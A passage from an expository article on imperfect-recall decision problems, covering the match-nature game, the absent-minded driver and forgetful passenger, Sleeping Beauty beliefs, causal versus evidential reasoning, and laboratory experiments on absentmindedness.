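Now suppose chance goes left. Under her plan she stops and gets 2, but she could get 3 by continuing and choosing left, so she wants to switch. If chance goes right, she is content with her plan, which gets her 4. If she switched after left and kept to her plan after right, she would get 3 or 4, for an average of 3.5. But she would then be choosing left at one node of the matching set and right at the other, which no permitted plan can do.

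No plan in this game is time-consistent, whereas the driver had one plan that he would never want to revise. If a plan prescribes right at the matching set, the agent will want to change it after chance goes left. If it prescribes left, she will want to change it after chance goes right. If it prescribes tossing a coin, she will want to change it in both cases.

Several proposed solutions to the driver's problem do not apply here. When this agent reconsiders, she knows where she is, so it makes no difference whether she uses frequency or path-based beliefs. The two moves of chance exclude each other and do not depend on what she does, so they are proper states in Savage's sense. Her actions also do not affect how likely she is to be at any node when she reconsiders, because she reconsiders at an information set with a single node, which she reaches half the time whatever she plans.

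### A switch she has to remember

Unlike the driver, who lost by acting on his second calculation at every junction, this agent gains half a point on average by acting on hers, provided she remembers that she changed her plan. If she forgets, she continues after left, reaches the matching set and chooses right, as she originally planned. She then gets −6 instead of the 2 for stopping, and her average falls to −1.

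If she does remember, the matching set no longer describes what she knows. Halpern raised this objection in 1997, and Halpern and Pass repeat it. An agent who switches plans only after chance goes left, and who always knows which plan she is using, can work out what chance did even though she has forgotten what she saw. Chance went left if she is using the new plan and right if she is using the old one.

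Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same gap as a question about timing. Someone who can wait to decide until she has seen chance's move can make a better choice at the matching set than someone who decides everything beforehand. They write that a complete model should specify whether the agent can choose when to decide, and how far she can use what she knows early on to influence her later actions.

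### The prompt as a memory aid

Halpern and Pass also build a reconsideration game for this problem. After the agent sees chance's move, she gets a prompt with probability ε. If she changes her plan, she remembers the new one.

This assumption forces them to divide the matching set. An agent who has had no prompt still cannot tell its two nodes apart. An agent who got a prompt after left has an information set of her own, and so does one who got a prompt after right. (There is also a separate set for an agent who gets her prompt only when she has to match, but by then she has forgotten chance's move and the prompt does not help her.)

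The best plan is now easy to find. If chance goes left, she stops unless she gets a prompt, in which case she continues and chooses left. If chance goes right, she continues and chooses right, with or without a prompt. After left she gets 3 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, and after right she always gets 4. Her average payoff is therefore

3 + ε/2.

This agent gains the most, half a point, when ε is 1, whereas the driver gained nothing in that case. She learns nothing from the prompt, since she already knows what chance did. The prompt helps her only because she can carry a conclusion into the matching set.

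If she forgets any change she makes, the nodes that follow a prompt go back into the ordinary matching set. An agent who gets a prompt after chance moves left could still continue, but she would then choose right, so she stops. Her average payoff is 3 whatever the value of ε.

### When she forgets her plan as well

Even the original best plan requires some memory, because the agent has to know to choose right at the matching set. If she has forgotten her plan but remembers the rules of the game, she can work it out again, since only one plan is best.

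Halpern and Pass change two payoffs to show when this fails. If chance went right, the agent now gets −6 for choosing left and 3 for choosing right, so the two sides of the tree mirror each other. Two plans now tie for best, with an average payoff of 2.5. She can continue only if chance went left and then choose left, or continue only if chance went right and then choose right. If she forgets which plan she picked, she is in the same position as the owner of the safe.

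If she guesses, she gets 3 or −6 with equal probability, an average of −1.5. She would do better to stop whichever way chance went and take 2, and Halpern and Pass think a prudent agent might well do so. Even a moderate risk of forgetting justifies stopping. If she forgets her plan with probability f and then guesses, continuing is worth 3 − 4.5f on average, which is more than 2 only if f is below 2/9.

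In this version, an agent who forgets both chance's move and her plan averages 2. One who remembers only her plan averages 2.5, and one who remembers chance's move averages 3. A firm habit of breaking ties, such as always preferring left, would help the first agent as much as remembering her plan, because she could rely on it both when choosing a plan and when carrying it out.

### Changes that fit the information set

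The reconsideration game shows what happens if the agent can change her plan and remember the change. In Halpern and Pass's main proposal, which they regard as a notion of equilibrium judged in advance, she instead commits to a plan before the game. But the plan must also be best at every information set, given that she has reached it, including sets the plan itself would never reach. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982 for players with perfect recall, has the same requirement.

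Whether the best plan passes then depends on which changes the agent may consider when she tests it. Halpern and Pass let a change made at one information set extend to a later set only if every node in the later set comes after some node in the earlier one. In the match-nature game, one node in the matching set can be reached only if chance goes right, so it does not come after the node for left. An agent who tests her plan at the node for left can therefore change only whether she stops. If she continues, she will choose right and get −6, so she stops, and the best plan passes.

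The justification for this rule is that the agent still judges the plan from before the start. Choosing left at the matching set would help her if chance went left but hurt her if it went right, and in advance she cares about both cases. Halpern and Pass ask why someone who knows that chance went left should care about a node she will certainly not reach. They consider it perfectly reasonable to study agents who reconsider, but they use the reconsideration game for that.

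Testing one information set at a time is not enough, because the plan worth 2.5 also passes. No change at a single set helps her. Under that plan she chooses left at the matching set, so continuing after right would get her −2, and she prefers to stop. After left, she already gets the 3 she wants.

Halpern and Pass therefore also allow changes at several information sets together. Every node in the matching set comes after either the node for left or the node for right, so a change made at both of these nodes may extend to the matching set. The agent can then replace the plan worth 2.5 with the plan worth 3, and only the plan worth 3 passes their test. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. For a single agent, such an equilibrium is always a best plan in advance, and with perfect recall the additional changes make no difference.

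This definition protects the best plan partly by construction, because the changes it allows include a change at every information set at once, which amounts to comparing whole plans before the start. It specifies precisely which plan to commit to, but it gives an agent who has seen chance go left no further reason to think she is bound by that commitment.

### Instructions to a later self

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, also defends the best plan, but he asks what the agent could get her later self to do. In his version of the game, she can take 3 at the start or play. If she plays and stops after seeing chance's move, she gets 2. If she continues, matching chance's move gets her 5 after left and 6 after right, and failing to match it gets her nothing. Her best plan is to play, stop after left, and continue after right and choose right, which gives her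 an average of 4. But if chance goes left, she would rather continue and choose left, to get 5 instead of 2.

Battigalli finds it hard to make sense of this wish. At the matching set, the agent will see nothing that conflicts with her original plan, so she will believe that she has followed it. Under that plan she gets there only if chance went right, so she will choose right. He considers this belief part of having a plan, which he describes as both a set of instructions and a way of coordinating the agent's expectations at different moments. If she has some way of changing what she will believe later, it belongs in the tree, which makes the decision problem a different one.

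He thinks the point is even clearer for a team. Suppose one player makes the early decisions and a colleague does the matching. If the first player continues after left, the colleague will infer that chance went right. The first player cannot correct this mistake, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

This is why Battigalli's test, constrained time consistency, gives a reconsidering agent control over only her present action and her actions at information sets that her plan would never reach. If she arrives at one of those sets, she can tell that she abandoned the plan. In another of his examples, she can take 8 at once, or pick one of two options and later try to match her own forgotten choice. The best match is worth 9. If she planned to take the 8 but finds that she has to match, she knows that she gave up the 8 and can guess that she was going for the 9. The guess is safe if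 the other option could never have yielded as much as 8. Battigalli is less confident of it if that option yields between 8 and 9.

With perfect recall, Battigalli's test is equivalent to ordinary time consistency, because an agent who departs from her plan always remembers doing so. In the match-nature game, the plans worth 3 and 2.5 both pass, as they do when Halpern and Pass test one information set at a time. But the two tests can disagree. Suppose the agent plans to stop whatever chance does, and to toss a fair coin if she finds herself at the matching set. Battigalli's test rejects this plan. Because the plan never reaches the matching set, after chance goes left she can continue and instruct her later self to choose left, for 3 instead of 2. Under Halpern and Pass's rule for a single set, she cannot change the coin toss. Continuing is then worth −1.5 after left and 1 after right, so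 she stops in both cases. The coin toss is acceptable if, at the matching set, she would assign probability 2/5 to chance having gone left. The plan therefore passes, although it fails once they allow changes at several sets together.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that Battigalli's restriction suits a team whose members cannot communicate well. But they reply that a member who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. In their example, an officer in the field can order the artillery to fire without being able to describe the enemy's position.

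In the match-nature game, though, an order reveals as much as a description. Chance has two moves, and a different choice matches each, so if the agent's colleague hears "choose left" and knows how she reasons, he or she knows that chance went left. The order divides the matching set just as a remembered switch does. It also conveys the same information as a written note, which Piccione and Rubinstein's trees do not allow. On this example, Battigalli seems to be right that a tree with orders would be a different tree. Piccione and Rubinstein's more general point still holds, since people often remember a decision after forgetting the reasons for it, but a single matching set describes such people poorly.

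### When a review cannot upset the plan

The owner of the safe also forgets, but she never wants to revise a best plan. Her problem meets Piccione and Rubinstein's two-part condition, under which the best plans and the time-consistent plans are the same. The first part is that no path visits an information set twice. The second is that if chance separates two nodes in the same information set, the agent has passed through the same information sets to reach each node.

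The match-nature game fails the second part. Chance separates the two nodes of the matching set, and the agent reaches one through the node for left and the other through the node for right.

Their proof starts with an agent who has a best plan, reaches some information set and finds that a switch would raise her expected utility. Suppose every later information set is divided into the nodes that come after this point and the nodes that do not, so that she can include the switch in her plan from the start. In the divided tree, some fixed plan does at least as well as the old plan with the switch. A fixed plan takes only one action at each of the agent's own nodes, so it can lead to both parts of a divided set only if chance separates them. The condition rules this out, because the agent has passed through the point of the switch on the way to one part but not the other. The fixed plan therefore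 reaches at most one part of each divided set, and she can follow the instruction for that part throughout the set. This makes the improved plan available in the original tree, so the original plan was not the best one.

In the match-nature game, the agent needs "left" in one part of the matching set and "right" in the other, and no single instruction can replace both.

The condition can also fail when the agent never learns anything about chance's move. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's trees, she may face two information sets, and chance determines which comes first. She can tell the sets apart but does not know their order. Suppose she gets 4 for stopping at the first set she meets, nothing for stopping at the second, and 3 for never stopping. Her best plan is to stop at both sets, which guarantees 4. But if she plans to continue at both, then at each set she thinks it equally likely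 that the set is her first or her second. Stopping now is worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 3, so she never wants to revise this plan, even though it gives her 3 instead of 4. The best plan is also time-consistent, so time consistency does not single it out.

Even where the condition holds, a plan can pass Battigalli's weaker test without being time-consistent. Suppose the owner of the safe gets 2 for setting and entering code B, but only 1 for setting and entering code A. The plan "set A, enter A" passes the test because she would have to change both actions to gain anything, and under the test she can change only one. The plan is not time-consistent because in the evening she would rather switch to B for both.

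### What the forgetting costs

Berker and colleagues measure the effect of forgetting by comparing the agent's best payoff with the best she could get if she remembered everything. They call the ratio of the two payoffs the value of recall. To restore her memory, they divide her information sets only as much as perfect recall requires, so she regains what she once knew but learns nothing new.

In the match-nature game, remembering chance's move would divide the matching set in two. The agent could then always continue and match correctly, averaging 3.5. Her best plan without this memory averages 3, so forgetting lowers her average by half a point. The driver averages 4/3 and would get 4 with perfect recall, so forgetting lowers his by 8/3.

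The agent also gets 3.5 if she switches after left and otherwise keeps to her plan, so her gain from switching equals the whole value of her lost memory. This supports Halpern's objection. The driver's revision recovers a much smaller share of the value of his lost memory. Even if he used the revised coin only at the second junction, he would average 2, half of what he could get with perfect recall.

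The loss in points is a better measure here than the ratio. Berker and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative. Adding the same number to every payoff can always ensure this, but it changes the ratio. With 6 added to every payoff in the match-nature game, the averages are 9.5 and 9, and the ratio is about 1.06. For the driver, whose payoffs need no adjustment, the ratio is 3.

Berker and colleagues also prove that forgetting can reduce a lone agent's best payoff only if the tree has repeated visits or chance events. The safe owner's tree has neither, so she loses nothing as long as she knows her plan. The driver's tree has no chance events, so his entire loss comes from repeated visits. In the match-nature game, the entire loss comes from chance.

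They calculate an upper limit on the value of perfect recall for both the driver and the caller. The driver's limit depends on how easily a forgetful person can reach each destination. With the coin that gives him the best chance of getting home, he gets there with probability 1/4, so home is worth 1/4 × 4 = 1 to him. He can reach the motel with certainty, which is also worth 1. Perfect recall would get him 4, so it can multiply his payoff by at most 4 ÷ 1 = 4, though the actual factor is 3. The forgetful caller reaches the limit, because she gets through a quarter of the time and would always get through if she could remember.

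For a tree with one chance event and no repeated visits, the value of recall cannot exceed the number of outcomes chance can produce. Berker and colleagues show that a variant of the match-nature game reaches this limit. Chance picks one of n options, and the agent has to copy it twice, once while she can see it and once after she has forgotten it. She gets 1 if both copies are right and 0 otherwise. With perfect recall she always gets 1, while without it her expected payoff is at most 1/n.

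The agent in the match-nature game loses much less because she can stop before she forgets. If she always had to continue, her best strategy would be to choose left every time, for an average of 0.5, and she would lose 3 points by forgetting instead of half a point.

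## Bets and buy-out offers made during the trip

Reaching a junction changes how much the driver thinks his plan is worth, even if he doesn't want to revise it. He values his best plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 at a junction.

Suppose someone offers the driver a fixed sum to give up the trip and its payoff. In the bar he would think 4/3 a fair price, but at a junction he would refuse it, even though he knew in the bar that he would certainly reach one. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, treat this change in value as a separate puzzle from the question of which coin to toss.

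Whether he is right to refuse depends on how often the offer comes. Suppose he is offered 1.5 at every junction. Over 900 trips, he earns 1,200 if he always refuses, but he would earn 1,350 by accepting, since he would sell at the first junction every time. If the buyer instead turns up rarely and at random, three out of five offers come at the first junction and two at the second. The trips he keeps by refusing then earn 1.6 on average, so he is right to turn down 1.5.

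When the offer comes at every junction, the driver can also justify accepting. If he always accepts 1.5, he would have sold at the first junction, so he must be there now, and the trip ahead is worth only 4/3. Whether his policy is always to accept or always to refuse, he finds it better than the alternative.

### Drawing a trip or drawing a junction

Grove and Halpern claim that, under absentmindedness, the expected value of a game in the middle of play is "not well defined" without further assumptions. The game tree gives a probability for each outcome, but a driver on the road also does not know which visit this is, and the tree does not specify how to divide an outcome's probability among the visits that lead to it.

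They therefore work with pairs, each consisting of an outcome and a visit on the way to it. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the two probability measures that they compare. Imagine a camera that photographs the car at every junction. One could draw a trip at random and then draw one of that trip's photographs, or one could shuffle the photographs from all the trips together and draw one. With c = 2/3, the two methods give these probabilities:

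| Outcome and visit | Payoff | Draw a trip, then one of its photographs | Draw from all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area, first junction | 0 | 3/9 | 3/15 |
| Home, first junction | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Home, second junction | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Motel, first junction | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel, second junction | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Probability of the first junction | | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Expected payoff | | 4/3 | 1.6 |

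Drawing a trip at random and then one of its photographs gives the path-based belief about which junction it is, while drawing from all the photographs at once gives the frequency belief. Under the trip-first method, the average payoff equals the planning value for any plan, because the chances of drawing each of a trip's photographs add up to the probability of that trip. Drawing from all the photographs counts trips with two junctions twice. Those trips pay 4 or 1, while trips with one junction pay nothing, so the average rises from 4/3 to 1.6.

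Grove and Halpern conclude that no inconsistency arises under some reasonable assumptions. Other assumptions support Piccione and Rubinstein's figures, but Grove and Halpern say these assumptions are "such as to remove the appearance of paradox". The photographs make this fairly easy to accept, since there is no reason to expect an average over trips to equal an average over junctions.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the comparison doesn't settle which plan the driver should follow. A higher value for his present plan is no reason to drop it, because the other plans change in value too. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), Wlodek Rabinowicz grants that the driver's evaluation changes even though the driver foresaw the change in circumstances, but he thinks the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan.

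### Tickets at every junction

Aumann and colleagues isolate the change in value by taking away the driver's control. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a car exits at each of two junctions with probability 1/2. The passenger cannot influence the car, tell the junctions apart or remember whether she has passed one. At the start and at each junction, someone offers her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car continues past both.

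At the start, the $30 ticket has a 1/4 chance of winning $100, so it is worth $25 and she expects to lose $5 by buying it. At a junction, she gives probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second. The chance of winning is then 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the ticket is worth $33.33 and she expects to gain $3.33. She knew at the start that she would reach a junction and buy a ticket there, so it seems she should have been willing to buy one straight away.

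Both judgements are right. Over 400 trips, a passenger who buys a ticket at every junction buys 400 at first junctions and 200 at second junctions, for $18,000 in all. She holds two winning tickets on each of the 100 trips when the car continues past both junctions, so she collects $20,000. She gains $2,000, or $5 per trip.

The tickets bought at first junctions lose $5 each, the same as a ticket bought at the start, but those bought at second junctions gain $20 each. She would like to buy only at second junctions but can't, because she doesn't know which junction she is at. If she buys at every junction, the gains from the second junctions cover the losses from the first. A ticket bought at the start only adds another $5 loss.

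The passenger can buy the ticket again at the next junction, whereas the driver can sell his trip only once. She collects twice on a winning trip, so a calculation that counts the trip twice gives the right price. Aumann and colleagues add that planning and acting do not conflict here, because she would choose to buy if she had to set a rule for junctions at the start, and she also wants to buy when she is at one.

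A dealer might still be able to exploit the passenger. Schwarz remarks in a note to his draft on the driver that if a coin's value changes between the outset and the first junction, others can make a sure profit by buying it from the driver and selling it back. Similarly, a dealer could buy a ticket from the passenger for $26 at the start and sell her one for $32 at the first junction, leaving her $6 poorer wherever the car ends up.

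The trick works only if the dealer doesn't sell at the second junction. If he sells there too, she gains on average $1 from the sale at the start and $2 from the purchases on the road. And if she knows that he sells only at first junctions, she can infer from his offer that she is at the first one, so she won't pay more than $25.

Aumann and colleagues give another example, in which no information set occurs twice on a path. The chance of the prize is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later. One tree with these numbers has three equally likely routes. The first passes a red sign, the second passes a blue sign, and the third, which leads to the prize, passes both. A passenger who sees a sign forgets any sign she saw before. Whichever colour she sees, two equally likely routes remain, and one leads to the prize. A $100 ticket is worth $33.33 at the start and $50 at every sign, because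 she again holds two tickets whenever she wins.

### Halfers and thirders

Schwarz argues in the draft that the paradox disappears if the driver fully adopts the path-based belief, as in Grove and Halpern's trip-first measure. Schwarz connects the choice of belief with the Sleeping Beauty problem in philosophy. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2006) traces the problem to Piccione and Rubinstein's original article, from which Adam Elga took it up in 2000.

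Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer 1/2, the path-based belief, because that was her probability beforehand and she always knew that she would wake. Thirders answer 1/3, the frequency belief, because over many repetitions about a third of wakings follow heads.

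A driver who follows the halfers starts from the toss at the first junction. The known chance that it sends him on is c, so he gives c to the trips with two junctions and splits it equally, with c/2 for being at the first junction and about to continue, and c/2 for being at the second. The remaining 1 − c goes to being at the first junction and about to exit. His belief that he is at the first junction is therefore 1 − c/2. If he is there, his probability of continuing is

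(c/2) ÷ (1 − c/2) = c ÷ (2 − c).

With his best coin, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first junction, where he now expects to continue only half the time. Reaching the second junction is worth 2, so being at the first is worth 1. His expected payoff on the road is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. This equals his planning value, so he would accept the same buy-out price in the bar and on the road.

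### A coin that seems to change its odds

This agreement depends on the strange belief about coins mentioned earlier, which here changes a probability of 2/3 to 1/2 at the first junction. If the driver kept the path-based belief about the junctions but gave the coin its true probability, the plan would be worth 14/9, or about 1.56, and most of the gap would remain.

The photographs show where the odd belief comes from. If one photograph is drawn from each of 900 trips, the 300 trips that end in the disastrous area all yield pictures of the first junction. The other 600 trips yield about 300 pictures of each junction. The car is therefore about to continue in roughly half of the 600 pictures of the first junction. But only someone who knows how each trip ended can draw the photographs this way, and the driver has not yet made the toss.

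Schwarz replies that thirders also depart from a known chance. In a later blog post, Schwarz considers a Beauty who has a fair coin tossed each day she wakes. As a halfer, she gives tails on Monday's toss its known chance of 1/2, but she gives tails on today's toss only 3/8. As a thirder, she gives tails on today's toss 1/2, but tails on Monday's toss 2/3. For the driver with c = 2/3, the path-based belief assigns probability 2/3 to continuing at the first junction, whether already or now, and 5/9 to continuing at the current one. The frequency belief assigns 4/5 and 2/3, respectively.

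One of the two departures is stranger than the other. A driver who may already have passed the first junction has an ordinary reason to think that the coin there was more likely to send him on, but no comparable reason to doubt the coin he is about to toss. In a note to his published article, *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz reduces the difficulty by questioning whether a claim about "this" toss, as opposed to the toss at a particular junction, has an objective chance.

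Halpern offers another way to soften the problem. He separates Beauty's probability of heads given that it is Monday from her probability after she learns that it is Monday. If a driver with the path-based belief read "Exit 1" on a sign, he would be in a new information set that every trip reaches once. Starting afresh from there, he would give his coin its true probability of 2/3 of telling him to continue, so he would never have to bet on a toss at 1/2 while knowing where he was. However, he would no longer revise his beliefs in the usual way. Before reading the sign, he gave the coin a probability of 1/2 of telling him to continue if this was the first junction, but after learning that it is, he gives it 2/3.

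The frequency belief has awkward results too. Halpern describes a coin that lands tails with probability 0.01. Beauty wakes 9,900 times if it lands tails and once if it lands heads. A thirder who is nearly certain of heads before she falls asleep is 99% certain of tails when she wakes, although she knew all along that she would wake. Schwarz argues in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* that halfing is the most plausible answer if rationality requires a person's beliefs at one time to fit her beliefs at another, and that thirding follows if it doesn't.

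Even when applied in full, the path-based belief does not remove every change in value. It differs from the frequency belief only when a path returns to the same information set, so both give a probability of 1/2 for the passenger who has seen a red or blue sign. The value of her ticket still rises from $33.33 to $50, so it is hard to see the change in value itself as a sign that the frequency belief is mistaken.

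### A bet that loses on average

Piccione and Rubinstein raise another objection to the path-based belief. In the fifth example of their original article, chance goes left or right with equal probability. After left, the agent visits an information set once. After right, she visits it twice if she continues, and she always plans to continue. The visits are arranged as in Sleeping Beauty. The frequency belief gives 1/3 to each of the three nodes, while the path-based belief gives 1/2 to the node after left and 1/4 to each of the others.

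On every visit, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if she is at the node after left and costs her $1 otherwise. With the path-based belief, she expects to gain 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 1 = $0.05, so she accepts every time. Half the time she wins $1.10 and half the time she loses $2, for an average loss of $0.45. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a sort of "money pump", a series of trades that each look good but together leave the agent worse off. With the frequency belief, she would expect to lose $0.30 per bet and would refuse. This matches the average loss from accepting every bet, since she makes 1.5 visits on average and 1.5 × 0.30 = $0.45.

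She accepts this losing bet only if she evaluates one acceptance at a time. If she realises that accepting now means accepting on the other visit too, she sees that she is equally likely to win $1.10 or lose $2, and she refuses. The path-based belief then gives the right answer.

A thirder who reasons in this way has the opposite problem. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives a simple example. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and at each waking she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. Before the experiment, always choosing Left is worth 2.5 and always choosing Right is worth 2. But a thirder who assumes that she chooses alike at both wakings values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3. She chooses Right because she counts the two tails wakings twice, once in her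 belief and once in the payoff.

If tickets cost $35, the forgetful passenger loses an average of $2.50 per trip by buying at every junction. But if she made the mistake of combining the frequency belief with the whole trip's profit, she would expect to gain $8.33.

### Which coin each belief supports

The driver's choice of coin depends on the same two things, his belief and the scope he gives to a change. For each combination, the table shows the probability of continuing that he can settle on, meaning one he would not want to change once he expects to use it, with the average payoff per trip in brackets. The path-based belief has two rows, one where he keeps the coin's true odds at the first junction and one where he adjusts them as Schwarz does.

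| Belief | Change applies at this junction only | This and later junctions | All junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.667 (1.333) | 0.444 (1.185) | 0.528 (1.275) |
| Path-based, true coin odds | 0.743 (1.316) | 0.500 (1.250) | 0.577 (1.309) |
| Path-based, adjusted coin odds | none; switches at 0.743 | 0.543 (1.287) | 0.667 (1.333) |

Only two combinations lead to the best plan. One is the frequency belief with a change at this junction only, and the other is the full path-based belief with a change at all junctions.

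Whichever belief the driver uses, his calculation should account for the number of visits exactly once. The frequency belief already gives extra weight to trips with more junctions, so he should count the effect of only one action. The path-based belief gives every trip its original weight, so he should count the effects of all the actions he takes during the trip.

A driver who uses the frequency belief and assumes that a change applies at all junctions counts the visits twice, like the thirder who chose Right. He calculates that a fair coin is worth 1.67 and the best coin is worth 1.6, so he would pay up to about 0.07 to exchange his best coin for a fair one. The exchange would lower his average payoff from 4/3 to 5/4, before the fee.

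The middle column includes the second junction's contribution twice. The slope of the planning value is 4 − 6c, with 4 − 3c from the first junction and −3c from the second. A driver with the frequency belief who thinks his change will last counts the −3c once because he may be at the second junction, and again because he may be at the first and reach the second later. His total is 4 − 9c, which is zero at c = 4/9.

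With the path-based belief and a change at this junction only, the driver does not count the extra visit. If he gives the coin its true odds, he is indifferent between exiting and continuing at c = 0.743 and can settle there. With the adjusted odds he cannot, because a coin that continues with probability c now seems to continue at the first junction with the smaller probability c/(2 − c), except when c is 0 or 1. A driver who expects to use 0.743 therefore values exiting for certain and continuing for certain at 1.49 each, but tossing the coin at only 1.32. If he expects to use a lower c, he wants to continue for certain, and if he expects to use a higher one, he wants to exit for certain, so he never finds a choice he can keep. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, remarks on how odd it is that the driver's problem, on one interpretation, stays unstable even when he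 may randomize.

### What a choice causes and what it indicates

The outer columns correspond to causal and evidential decision theory. A causal reasoner treats his choice as changing only what he does at this junction, while an evidential reasoner also treats it as a sign of what he does at the other. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study two pairings in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. One combines causal theory with a general form of thirding, and the other combines evidential theory with a general form of halving. In both, a plan that is best at the start is always one the agent can settle on. The two pairings coincide when there is no absentmindedness.

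The middle column is harder to place. Schwarz writes in a note to his published article that Piccione and Rubinstein implicitly assume evidential theory, because they let the driver's new coin apply at the other junction too. He adds that neither they nor Aumann, Hart and Perry mention the connection with the two theories. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an encyclopedia-style entry, presents 4/9 as an answer within causal theory. A causal driver can't affect whether he has already passed the first junction, so his belief about that stays fixed while he chooses a coin for the road ahead.

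The calculation fits two descriptions of the driver's choice. If he can commit to a coin that decides his turns for the rest of the trip, its use at the next junction is an effect of his choice, and causal decision theory must count it. If he will choose again at that junction, his present choice is at most evidence of what he will do.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the pairing of causal theory and thirding to problems in which nobody forgets anything. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box. Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal theory usually recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed.

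In one version the predictor is right 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues model the predictor as tossing a fair coin. After heads, it fills the closed box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, so she is in Beauty's position, with one choice after heads and two after tails. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being simulated, in which case her choice causes the predictor to fill the box. By causal theory, the advantage of taking only the closed box over taking both is therefore 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Judged in advance, the advantage is $499,000 for the whole problem. The problem contains 1.5 choices on average, so the advantage per choice is also about $332,667.

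Cooper and colleagues show that suitable beliefs of this kind exist whenever the rest of the world depends smoothly enough on the agent's plan. If the world can change abruptly in response to a tiny change in her odds, then in some problems no reasonable belief about where she is will always let a causal reasoner accept the best plan.

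## Laboratory tests with forgetful drivers

Three teams of economists have run experiments to see what people actually do in the driver's position. All of them first had to deal with the fact that sober people remember whether they have just passed an exit. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics can neither make people absentminded nor check whether they are. Drugs might work, but they did not want to use them. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, mention hypnosis and "a series of swift blows to the head" as other suggestions.

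The teams found three milder methods: giving the two junctions to two people, overloading one person's memory, and letting a computer decide at random which junction a choice will apply to. With each method, a choice made on the road sets what happens at only one junction, though the participant may still expect to choose the same way at the other. Aumann, Hart and Perry say that a driver's choice never controls more than one junction, so the experiments build in their assumption.

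### Two people in one car

Huck and Müller tested Gilboa's version, in which two partners share the payoff and neither knows who acts first, so participants did not have to forget anything.

When the experimenters repeatedly re-paired participants at random, the choices strongly supported the equilibrium in which both partners exit with the same probability. This matches the driver's best plan, which is to exit with probability 1/3 under Piccione and Rubinstein's payoffs. Participants who kept the same partner learned a different equilibrium, in which one always exits and the other always stays. It pays more than any plan available to the driver. The partners could use their shared history to take different roles, just as the driver could use a red and a blue exit sign to tell the exits apart.

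Deck and Sarangi object that a second person adds motives the driver doesn't have. Someone who exits may be taking a risk with her partner's money, and there is evidence that people in experiments like to leave others a decision to make. Both motives could affect the exit rate, and the second would lower it, so the result may understate how much people want to exit. A more basic limitation is that Huck and Müller did not ask participants for a plan before the trip, so participants chose afresh in every round and had no announced plan to revise. The experiment is good evidence that people can find the equilibrium of Gilboa's game, but it doesn't test whether a driver changes his mind.

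### Five seconds per map

Deck and Sarangi had each person play the driver alone and tried to make that person forget earlier decisions. They gave handheld computers to 54 students at the University of Arkansas, often in busy places such as the student union. Every five seconds the screen showed a map with three payoffs of between $1 and $5, for the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. In those five seconds, the student had to tap "exit" or "stay" and also match a letter for 10 cents. Psychologists call this divided attention, and it weakens people's memory of things they were able to respond to at the time.

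Over 30 periods, students saw each of 15 maps twice, but never twice in a row. Their first tap on a map counted as their choice at the first exit, and their second tap counted as their choice at the second exit. Students who had already exited still saw the map again, but their second tap had no effect.

Afterwards the students looked at 16 maps and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly identified as seen or new. They averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, not counting the maps from the first and last periods, which people tend to remember. Guessing would give an average of 7. They recognised 63% of the maps they had seen, but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones.

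The table gives the results for the six maps on which the second exit pays most.

| Payoffs: first exit, second exit, end | Exit rate in the best randomised plan | Students who took the first exit | Students who stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $5, $2 | 33% | 65% | 22% |
| $2, $5, $3 | 25% | 77% | 12% |
| $3, $5, $1 | 75% | 69% | 17% |
| $2, $4, $1 | 67% | 65% | 17% |
| $1, $4, $3 | 0% | 36% | 43% |
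| $2, $5, $4 | 0% | 64% | 18% |

The first map has the driver's payoffs with a dollar added to each. The students exited 65% of the time on both showings, almost exactly the 2/3 that the driver arrives at when he revises his best plan. This match looks like a coincidence, because four of the six rates are between 64% and 69%, although the best exit rate for those four maps ranges from 0% to 75%. The last two maps differ only by a dollar at every destination, which should make no difference, yet the share taking the first exit rises from 36% to 64%. Deck and Sarangi call the behaviour on the last map perplexing, where exiting is not the best choice by either the calculation in the bar or the one on the road.

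On three maps where the end of the road had the largest payoff, over 40% of the students reached the end every time. Fewer than 2% would have done so by chance, so they were not tapping at random. It seems more likely that five seconds is enough to spot the largest payoff but not enough to work out how to reach a second exit.

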